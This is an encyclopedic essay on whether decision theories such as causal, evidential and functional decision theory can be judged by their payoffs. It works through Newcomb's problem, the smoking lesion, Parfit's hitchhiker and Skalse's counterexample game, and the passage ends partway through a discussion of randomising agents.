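# Can decision theories be judged by their payoffs across all games?

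## Decision theories and the games that divide them

A decision theory is a rule that determines, for any decision problem, which options an agent may rationally choose given her wants and beliefs. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act that they expect to cause the best results. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that would give them the best news about the outcome. Followers of the newer functional decision theory (FDT) choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

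Decision theories lead to the same choice in most everyday situations, but to different choices in a small family of thought experiments, where followers of one theory can end up a thousand times richer than followers of another. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences in wealth count for or against a theory.

### The parts of a decision problem

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states, outcomes, utilities and credences. Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the ways the world might be that bear on the result, and an act together with a state fixes an outcome. Utilities are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. Credences are her degrees of belief, which she expresses as probabilities. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to the agent's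 credence in the state that leads to it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i)\,U(O_i)$$

Here *O*ᵢ is the outcome of *A* in state *S*ᵢ. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all pick an act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in the sum.

An example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how the disagreement can arise. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, studying costs her an evening's fun for nothing; if she is going to fail, the same holds. Not studying is better in every state, or, as decision theorists put it, not studying *dominates* studying. The reasoning is bad because studying makes passing more likely. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Give a pass utility 1 with studying and 5 without, and a fail utility −8 with studying and −2 without.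 Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So she should study. Her credence in each state has to vary with the act under consideration, and the formula becomes

$$EU(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i \text{ if } A)\,U(O_i)$$

The three theories amount to three readings of that "if".

Game theorists reserve the word "game" for problems in which the outcome depends on what other agents choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that these problems need no separate decision theory, because the other players' choices can serve as the states. When the other player is a predictor, her possible predictions are the states, and the agent has credences about them just as she might about tomorrow's weather. For comparing payoffs, it is more convenient to count any decision problem with specified options and payoffs as a game,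 whether or not it contains another player.

### Three ways of supposing an act

A woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, you will suspect that she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100 and you ask what would have happened had she taken the $1 instead, she would have been $99 poorer. The example comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which introduced FDT under that name, and it illustrates two ways to suppose an act. You can treat the act as news and update your beliefs, or you can imagine changing the act and trace what would follow.

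EDT uses the first kind. Write *V* for the utility of the outcome, *x* for what the agent has observed and E for expectation, that is, the probability-weighted average. Then

$$EU_{EDT}(a) = E(V \mid \text{Obs}=x,\ \text{Act}=a)$$

This is ordinary conditional probability. Conditioning on the act changes the probability of whatever correlates with it, including past events that the act could not have affected. The calculation needs no information about causes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that one could estimate the numbers by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they saw, did and received.

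CDT uses the second kind:

$$EU_{CDT}(a) = E(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x)$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. It sets the act directly, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. Other versions of CDT don't use graphs. In Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), the agent asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. In David Lewis's version, she divides her credence among complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, and averages over those hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions give equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

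FDT keeps the *do* operator and applies it somewhere else:

$$EU_{FDT}(a) = E(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a))$$

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) stands for the output of her decision procedure when it runs on those inputs. An example with calculators shows why someone would intervene on that output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. On their view, a good enough predictor of an agent is like a second calculator, so it makes no sense to imagine the agent's procedure giving a different answer while an accurate model of it still gives the old one.

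The drawback is that FDT requires asking what would be true if a mathematical fact were different, because it is a mathematical fact that a procedure outputs "cooperate" on a given input. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for the graphs that FDT requires, and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It does little harm in the standard thought experiments, because the story specifies what depends on the procedure.

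The three formulas give the same number when everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, which is why the student gets the same advice from all three. They can disagree only when something correlates with the act without being an effect of it, and the easiest way to construct such a case is to add a predictor.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to other philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the guess was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing, and then left.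 The agent knows all this and wants only money, so a dollar can stand for a unit of utility.

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT treats each act as evidence about the prediction. Box B is 99% likely to be full if she one-boxes and 1% likely if she two-boxes.

$$EU_{EDT}(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

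$$EU_{EDT}(\text{two boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

She takes one box. The calculation requires her to give both acts a nonzero probability beforehand, because she can't condition on an event to which she assigns probability zero.

A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can alter the contents of box B. Let *p* be her credence that the million is there. It is the same *p* on either supposition:

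$$EU_{CDT}(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU_{CDT}(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is. If she also knows that the predictor can follow this argument, she will expect box B to be empty but will still take both boxes.

FDT assigns the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but calculates them in a way that resembles CDT. The agent imagines her procedure outputting "one box". She would then take one box, and the predictor's model of her would very probably have given the same answer, so box B would very probably be full. She takes one box without supposing that any signal travels back in time.

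People who first meet Newcomb's problem often find one answer obvious, but they disagree about which. The case for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who has done it received a million dollars. To support two-boxing, Nozick imagined a friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. Since the agent can predict this, it is hard to see why she should wait for the signal or need the friend at all.

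The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability *r* whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*r* on the evidential calculation and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*, so EDT favours one-boxing once *r* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis published this threshold in 1979, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) arrives at the same figure. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the more general condition that EDT favours one-boxing when switching from one box to two raises the probability of a two-box prediction by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here one in a thousand.

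In Newcomb's own version, the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who tries to decide by flipping a coin. Later versions mostly omit this rule. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, instead assumes that the predictor can foresee coin flips too, so the payoff depends on which boxes the agent takes and not on how she decides.

### Three more games

Other games divide the theories differently. The table's verdicts on the transparent version are for an agent who sees that box B is full.

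| Game | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain (standard version) | Smoke |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Once she sees the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking $1,001,000 over $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT and foresees this would pay to be blindfolded before she could see into the boxes.

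A follower of FDT one-boxes even when she can see the million in box B. She asks what happens if her procedure, given the sight of a full box, outputs "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and she takes $1,000,000. Otherwise box B is empty and she takes both boxes for $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If the procedure outputs "two boxes" instead, she gets $1,001,000 in the one case in a hundred where the predictor errs and $1,000 in the rest, so her expected payoff is $11,000. Many people find this calculation hard to accept because it includes situations that she can see are not her own. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that most philosophers think two-boxing is rational here.

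We can describe her as following a *policy*, a plan that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. Her policy is "take box B alone if it is full, take both boxes if it is empty". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies rather than single acts, though the choice of version makes no difference in the games they discuss.

The Prisoner's Dilemma divides the theories without a predictor. Two people in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they reason alike. A follower of CDT defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. A follower of EDT cooperates, because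 her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too. A follower of FDT cooperates because the same decision procedure produces both choices. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same, and he used this against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life, and the theories disagree even when the other player is only a little like oneself.

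The smoking lesion problem was meant as a counterexample to EDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining a sure sign of its absence, EDT's expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. A follower of EDT therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke. FDT treats the lesion differently from Newcomb's predictor because the predictor models the agent's decision procedure, whereas the lesion would cause cancer at the same rate whatever that procedure's output.

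It is unclear how much this counts against EDT. Its defenders answer with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, then an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence, and lighting the cigarette adds none. Her credence in cancer is then the same whether she smokes or not, and EDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, concede that its defenders can fairly object that in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them would not exist. They call the problem badly confused, discuss it for its history and base their case against EDT on other examples.

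Newcomb's problem has proved harder to dismiss. One-boxers leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, which prompted the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, a committed two-boxer, reported it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). The payoffs seem to count against two-boxing unless, as two-boxers reply, the predictor merely set out to reward irrationality.

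## The case for judging a decision theory by its payoffs

The taunt rests on the thought that people fail to get what they want because they lack the ability, believe false things or have bad luck, and that it would be odd if being rational were another obstacle. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) turns this thought into a test. The test holds the agents' goals fixed, removes every difference in ability, belief and luck, and counts as most rational the decision makers who then tend to do best. He calls theories that aim to pass such a test "success-first" decision theories.

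*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) had already proposed a more cautious principle. If we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, we have a prima facie reason to favour the first theory, though other considerations could outweigh it. The word "generally" matters because wealth in a single game proves little. Followers of EDT get rich in Newcomb's problem but not in the transparent version, and they do worse than followers of CDT in a betting game that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius.

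In that game, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, a follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she wins and loses less if she loses. On average, she loses $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction because it concerns nothing that her bet could change. She bets on the Yankees every time and wins $7 on average.

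According to Meacham, such comparisons have force because followers of the losing theory can make them too. An ideal reasoner who follows that theory can foresee that people who choose one act will generally end up richer than people who choose another, yet she still makes the same choice as the poorer group.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that good ways of deciding reliably produce what the agent values, given what she believes. He likens this to reliabilism, the view that good ways of forming beliefs are those that reliably produce true ones. Most decision theorists instead look for plausible axioms, derive a theory from them and only then consider how its followers fare. Greene thinks his approach makes rationality useful in explanation. Once we allow for differences in the accuracy of people's beliefs, we can predict that rational agents will tend to do better, and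 we can often cite someone's irrationality to explain why she did worse.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued for a similar approach to game theory. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Nothing in the standard axioms favours either answer, so the textbook advice is to pick at random, which wins half the time. In experiments a large majority of people say "heads", so they match more than half the time. If 80% of people say "heads", for instance, two people will match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whether or not anyone can derive it from first principles.

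### Decision theory as a drug trial

Greene compares evaluating an act or a decision theory to testing a drug. A pharmacist varies the treatment, measures the disease and holds other influences steady. In the analogy, the act or theory corresponds to the treatment, and getting what the agent wants corresponds to recovery. Decision theorists don't have to say which outcomes are good, just as pharmacists don't have to define a cure. Unlike pharmacists, decision theorists run thought experiments. They want to know how well a theory serves its followers across possible worlds, so they work out the results from the description of a game.

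Every experiment needs an independent variable, the thing the experimenter deliberately changes. Greene shows how much depends on the choice of variable with a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce. A rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he predicted her answer and, if he expected her to refuse, put $1,000,000 into her account. Accepting the $1,000 corresponds to taking both boxes.

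An experimenter who varies acts to learn their effects has to hold fixed whatever the acts don't cause, including Friday's deposit. With the deposit fixed, accepting leaves a participant exactly $1,000 richer than refusing, which is the familiar argument for taking both boxes.

Now suppose she gives the participants different decision theories before Friday, lets the psychologist make his predictions and compares the participants' wealth afterwards. Participants whose theory recommends refusing tend to have a million dollars, and those whose theory recommends accepting tend to have a thousand. This is still an experiment about causes, because the theory a participant holds on Friday affects the prediction.

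An experimenter could also look only for correlations by varying the acts, leaving the prediction uncontrolled, and recording the average return on each act. Greene calls this a nonstandard experiment, but he thinks followers of EDT have no reason to object, since they already deny that rational choice depends on causes.

| What the experimenter studies | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
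|---|---|---|
| Effects of acts | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Correlations with acts | One box | Two boxes |
| Effects of decision theories | One box | One box |

People usually describe Newcomb's problem as a dispute between causal and evidential versions of expected utility. Greene thinks this is a distraction, because someone who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing if she studies the effects of decision theories.

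Experiments can't settle which variable to study. Greene studies theories on the grounds that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance, and that if we judge rationality by the effects of acts, rational agents will do worse than others in games like Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can accept that consequence, but Greene says they should do so openly, without claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality. The philosopher Jack Spencer, who reviewed the book containing Greene's chapter, reports that most of its contributors apply rationality primarily to choices. Greene is among the minority who explore applying it to the dispositions that lead to choices.

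### How to experiment on a belief

Greene regards one problem with the analogy as the largest obstacle to his approach. Most decision theorists hold that what an agent should do depends on her beliefs, even if they are false. A drug acts on a patient's actual body, but it is unclear how anyone could run a trial on a set of beliefs.

His solution is to construct an "experimental resolution", a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. It takes three steps:

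1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the game requires, including her probabilities and her views about what depends on what.
2. Specify a situation in which the objective chances match those probabilities, so that no error in her beliefs can affect the result.
3. Work out how well agents do on average in that situation with different acts or different decision theories.

Philosophers were already doing this without saying so. In Nozick's original account of Newcomb's problem, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Her confidence doesn't determine how much money anyone receives, because she could be wrong. To conclude that one-boxers tend to be richer, we have to assume that the predictor is as reliable as she believes. If she thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, the resolution contains a predictor with that accuracy. One-boxers then average $990,000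 and two-boxers $11,000, the same figures as before.

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. The resolution must therefore contain an independent process that gives the lesion to some share of the population, say 20%. With the probabilities from the standard story, the chance of cancer is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206 for followers of every theory. Smokers average $795,000 and abstainers $794,000. Greene concludes that abstaining is irrational because it gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. He considers this a better reason than the usual appeal to intuition.

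The two verdicts differ because of what step 2 assumes about the effects of holding a theory. If the agent's decision theory did influence the lesion, Greene says, the case would be a Newcomb problem. His experiment starts when an agent could adopt a theory, so her theory also can't count as influencing a prediction that someone made before she was born. Greene says that such a case tests something else, perhaps the process that produces agents. One-boxers still leave with more money than two-boxers in that case, which is why Meacham uses it against CDT. The case therefore counts if we simply compare the wealth of different theories' followers, but not under Greene's causal version of the test.

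Some games may have no usable resolution, but Greene argues that this shouldn't affect how we judge games that do have one. Similarly, people who adopt a special rule for choosing when they don't know the probabilities have no reason to keep using it when they know them.

He gives Death in Damascus, a story Gibbard and Harper made famous, as an example of a game in which the effects of acts are hard to measure but the effects of theories are easy to measure. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he was predicted to choose. The prediction is very reliable. If the man leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he would live longer in Damascus. If he leans towards Damascus, the reverse holds. The effects he expects from each act keep changing as he deliberates, so there is no settled situation in which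 to measure them. The effects of theories are easy to measure because nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow. If one city is more pleasant, the best theories send their followers there.

In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the man can pay $1 to decide by a coin toss that Death can't predict. Half of those who pay survive and nearly everyone else dies, so the payoff criterion favours theories that recommend paying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of CDT would keep her dollar, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so behaves as if she already had at least an even chance of survival. Greene sketches a defence of CDT in which a follower who finds the two cities equally good has to break the tie somehow, and could regard the coin as a tie-breaker worth paying for.

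### Three earlier success-first theories

Greene requires a success-first theory to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He examines three older proposals and finds a defect in each.

David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition for making decisions is rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. An agent with a rational disposition should then act on it. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan maximizes expected utility at some time *t*₀, and the plan includes a certain act at a later time *t*₁, the agent should perform that act at *t*₁. But Gauthier didn't specify *t*₀, and the best plan is to take one box if *t*₀ is before the predictor makes her prediction and both boxes if it is after. Gauthier later retreated to the view that an agent should carry out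 a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. An agent who holds this view still gets the benefits of keeping promises, but she can't make credible threats that would leave her worse off if she carried them out.

In Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" (1990), an agent who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution. If she learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction is made, she resolves to take one box and does so. In the usual version, she first hears about the prediction when she is standing in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Any theory that relies on actual commitments will have this weakness when the agent learns of a prediction only after it is made.

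Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" instead tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do, whether or not they ever had the chance. Meacham developed it in response to Satan's Apple, a puzzle with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4 and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so CDT and EDT both recommend accepting each one. She accepts them all and ends with a utility of −9. If she could bind herself in advance to take only the first hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

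Meacham's theory ranks "comprehensive strategies", which are policies that cover every decision problem. A comprehensive strategy *CS* has a cohesive expected utility of

$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\,u(w_i)$$

Here the *w*ᵢ are the ways the world might be, *u* gives the agent's utilities and *ic* gives her initial credences. The colon stands for "if she followed", which can be read causally or evidentially. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. Meacham prefers to interpret *ic* as her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence.

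Critics asked why an agent should follow her initial credences when she now knows more. Meacham replied that the theory takes account of what she has learned. A strategy assigns acts to decision problems, and a decision problem includes the agent's current credences, so she can do different things after learning different facts. Her initial credences determine only which strategy is best. If the critics mean that the only reasonable strategy is the one that looks best by her current credences, he thinks they are assuming that standard decision theory is correct.

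Greene's objection concerns the colon. On the evidential reading, he argues, the theory recommends abstaining in the smoking lesion problem. On the causal reading it recommends smoking, but its advice in Newcomb's problem depends on a peculiar probability. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor makes her prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent who sets aside all her evidence doesn't know whether that moment has passed. Let *q* be her ur-prior probability that it hasn't. A strategy of one-boxing gains her $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses her $1,000 if it isn't, so she should adopt it only if

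$$999{,}000\,q > 1{,}000\,(1-q)$$

which means that *q* must exceed 0.001. It is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should give to living before a certain date. Moving the prediction closer to the earliest date at which she might be living would also lower *q*, and could change the theory's advice to two-boxing, although one-boxers would be just as rich as before.

In his dissertation, Greene had proposed "inceptive maximization" as a successor to Gauthier's and McClennen's theories. Its followers act on the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning. By 2018 he thought FDT might solve the problem about dates, because its followers consider what depends logically on their decision procedure and don't need to ask when the prediction was made. He added that the way to find out was to test FDT by its results.

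### The argument for FDT from its results

Yudkowsky and Soares make their main case for FDT in the same terms. They compare theories by "utility achieved", the average utility a follower could expect if she faced the same game repeatedly. Like Greene, they consider only agents with accurate beliefs about the game. They point out that watching someone play chess while believing she is playing checkers would reveal little about how well she makes decisions.

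Their clearest example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which FDT does better than both CDT and EDT. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying would neither benefit her nor give her evidence of anything good, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. Their followers can foresee this, so they can't honestly promise to pay. If the driver judges honest and dishonest promises with equal accuracy, they can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A follower of FDT pays and can truthfully say that she will, so she can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

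Yudkowsky and Soares note that the hitchhiker's choice has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, although many philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. They give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem. First, followers of CDT and EDT would commit to leaving it if they had advance notice, and it seems strange to approve of the commitment but not of acting as though one had made it. Second, followers of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain, which counts against their theory because a rational agent shouldn't expect to lose by learning more. Third, followers of FDT end up with more utility.

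The case rests mainly on the argument from utility. Yudkowsky and Soares would endorse self-binding or self-blinding if getting more utility required it, so the other two arguments have force only because FDT achieves the same results without those practices. They also ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter, and argue that everyone, including supporters of CDT and EDT, should be glad to hear that she follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange to call another theory correct and then hide its textbooks from her in case she came to believe it.

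A defender of CDT can agree that it is good to have a daughter who follows FDT and still deny that her choices are rational. The example assumes that the theory we should want people to follow is also the correct theory of rational choice. It also assumes that followers of FDT do better overall, which a few favourable games can't show.

### Stating the criterion exactly

Let *V*(*T*, *G*) be the expected payoff in game *G* for a follower of theory *T* who has accurate beliefs about the game. If *T* permits several acts in *G*, *V* also depends on how its followers choose among them. The table gives *V* in dollars for the games discussed so far, assuming that the predictor and the driver are right 99% of the time. The figures for the smoking lesion assume that 20% of people have the lesion and that followers of EDT abstain.

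| Game | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 11,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | 11,000 | 11,000 | 990,010 |
| Smoking lesion | 795,000 | 794,000 | 795,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −990,000 | −990,000 | −10,990 |

FDT matches or beats the other two theories in every row. CDT and EDT are harder to compare, because EDT does better in Newcomb's problem and CDT does better in the smoking lesion problem.

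The payoff criterion could support three different claims about a best theory. The strongest is universal optimality, which requires a single theory to do at least as well as every other theory in every game. In symbols, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

$$\exists T\ \forall G\ \forall T':\ V(T,G) \geq V(T',G)$$

A weaker claim limits the games to some class *F*, such as the games that we consider fair:

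$$\exists T\ \forall G \in F\ \forall T':\ V(T,G) \geq V(T',G)$$

The third claim allows a theory to lose some games if it does well enough in others. Give each game a weight *w*(*G*) for how common or important it is. A theory *T* has the best weighted average if, for every other theory *T*′,

$$\sum_G w(G)\,V(T,G) \geq \sum_G w(G)\,V(T',G)$$

A universally optimal theory would also be best in any restricted class of games and on any weighted average of payoffs, but a theory could be best in either of these weaker senses without being universally optimal. Averaging makes it possible to rank two theories when each does better than the other in some games. If the only games were Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, EDT would earn $979,000 more than CDT in the first and $1,000 less in the second. CDT would have the better average only if smoking lesion problems were more than 979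 times as common as Newcomb problems. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which have to be justified.

It is easy to confuse universal optimality with the claim that every game has some best-performing theory:

$$\forall G\ \exists T\ \forall T':\ V(T,G) \geq V(T',G)$$

This reverses the order of the first two symbols and is almost trivial. In any given game, some theory's followers will do at least as well as any other theory's, though the best theory may differ from game to game. The only exceptions are games with no highest payoff, such as one Meacham mentions in which an agent names any whole number and receives that many dollars.

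Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could in principle outperform both CDT and EDT by switching between them. But copying the best theory's advice in each game yields a universally optimal theory only if an agent's payoff in one game doesn't depend on what the agent would do in another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a game that breaks this condition, "Newcomb's Revenge", in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she has worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge game, but people who would have two-boxed in the original leave with $1,001,000, while people who would have one-boxed leave with $1,000. No agent can come out best in both games, because they reward opposite dispositions.

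Schwarz uses the example against both cohesive decision theory and FDT. Their supporters assume that one-boxers gain in Newcomb problems and lose nothing elsewhere, but he sees no reason to think that anyone is more likely to meet the original game than the Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that no theory outperforms all others in all settings. They limited their claim to games in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that game. They knew of no such game in which FDT loses to a rival, but they hadn't proved that none exists, and they said they didn't yet have a formal account of optimality.

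Greene uses a weighted average for agents who have limited time and intelligence. An experimenter would specify a set of games, the agents' abilities and a time limit, and theories with higher averages under those conditions would count as better. For idealized agents, he considers the restricted claim, which covers only resolutions in which agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited reasoning power and the rewards don't refer to the theory they follow. He writes that it is an open question whether any theory is best in all of these resolutions, and he suspects that none is.

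Greene doesn't think this would refute the success-first approach, since no act is best in every situation either, and people still judge acts by their effects. The approach can still set a standard for each game separately, on which the rational act is the one recommended by a theory whose followers do best in that game. This standard assumes only that every game has a best-performing theory, which is nearly trivial. An agent who knows which game she is in can use it to choose an act, but it doesn't pick out one theory for her to follow in every game. On that question, Greene can say only that a theory is a better guide to the extent that it outperforms others in the games under study.

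## Games built to defeat any given decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares set aside games such as Newcomb's Revenge, which reward people for what they would do in a different game. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, constructs, for any decision theory X, a game in which followers of X do worse than followers of some other theory. This game is harder to set aside because a player's payoff depends only on which box she takes in it.

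### Skalse's box game

An agent faces two boxes and may take only one. The transparent box holds $1,000. Before she arrived, an organiser worked out what decision theory X permits in this game. If X permits taking the opaque box, he left it empty. Otherwise he put $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule. We can call this game DP(X), for "decision problem".

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory permits at least one option in every game. Some theories don't, such as Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism, which permits only options that the agent would still endorse once she had settled on them. Some games contain no such option. If X permits at least one option in DP(X), there are three cases.

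| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | Rival theory Y recommends | Follower of Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $0 or $1,000 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, Y can be a copy of X with this one answer reversed, and Y's followers end up $1,000 richer than X's. In the third case, followers of Y never do worse than followers of X, and they do better than any follower of X who takes the opaque box.

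FDT falls under the first case. A follower of FDT reasons that if her procedure outputs "opaque", the opaque box will be empty, and if it outputs "transparent", she will get $1,000. FDT therefore recommends the transparent box, and the organiser puts $2,000 in the opaque one. A follower of CDT who knows what FDT recommends can take the $2,000.

Defenders of CDT such as Joyce can say that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor gives them better options. Skalse points out that this reply doesn't work for DP(X), because every player finds the same boxes with the same contents. The organiser only has to compute what X permits, without predicting anyone's behaviour or knowing which theory the next player follows. Anyone who wants to exclude DP(X) as unfair therefore needs a principle for doing so, and Skalse thinks it isn't obvious what that would be.

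### Coin tosses, tie-breaks and priors

If X permits a follower to choose at random, taking the opaque box with some probability *p* greater than zero, the organiser leaves that box empty. Her average payoff is then $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the $1,000 she would get by taking the transparent box.

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post that had appeared on the forum LessWrong by 2012, describes a game aimed at people who randomise. It concerns timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. A predictor simulates a follower of TDT playing the game many times, then puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes she is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The least likely box can have a probability of at most 10%, so she can't have more than a 10% chance of winning. Her best plan is to take each box with equal probability, which puts the money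 in box 1. Followers of other theories can work this out, take box 1 and win every time. With a thousand boxes, the follower of TDT would win only one time in a thousand.

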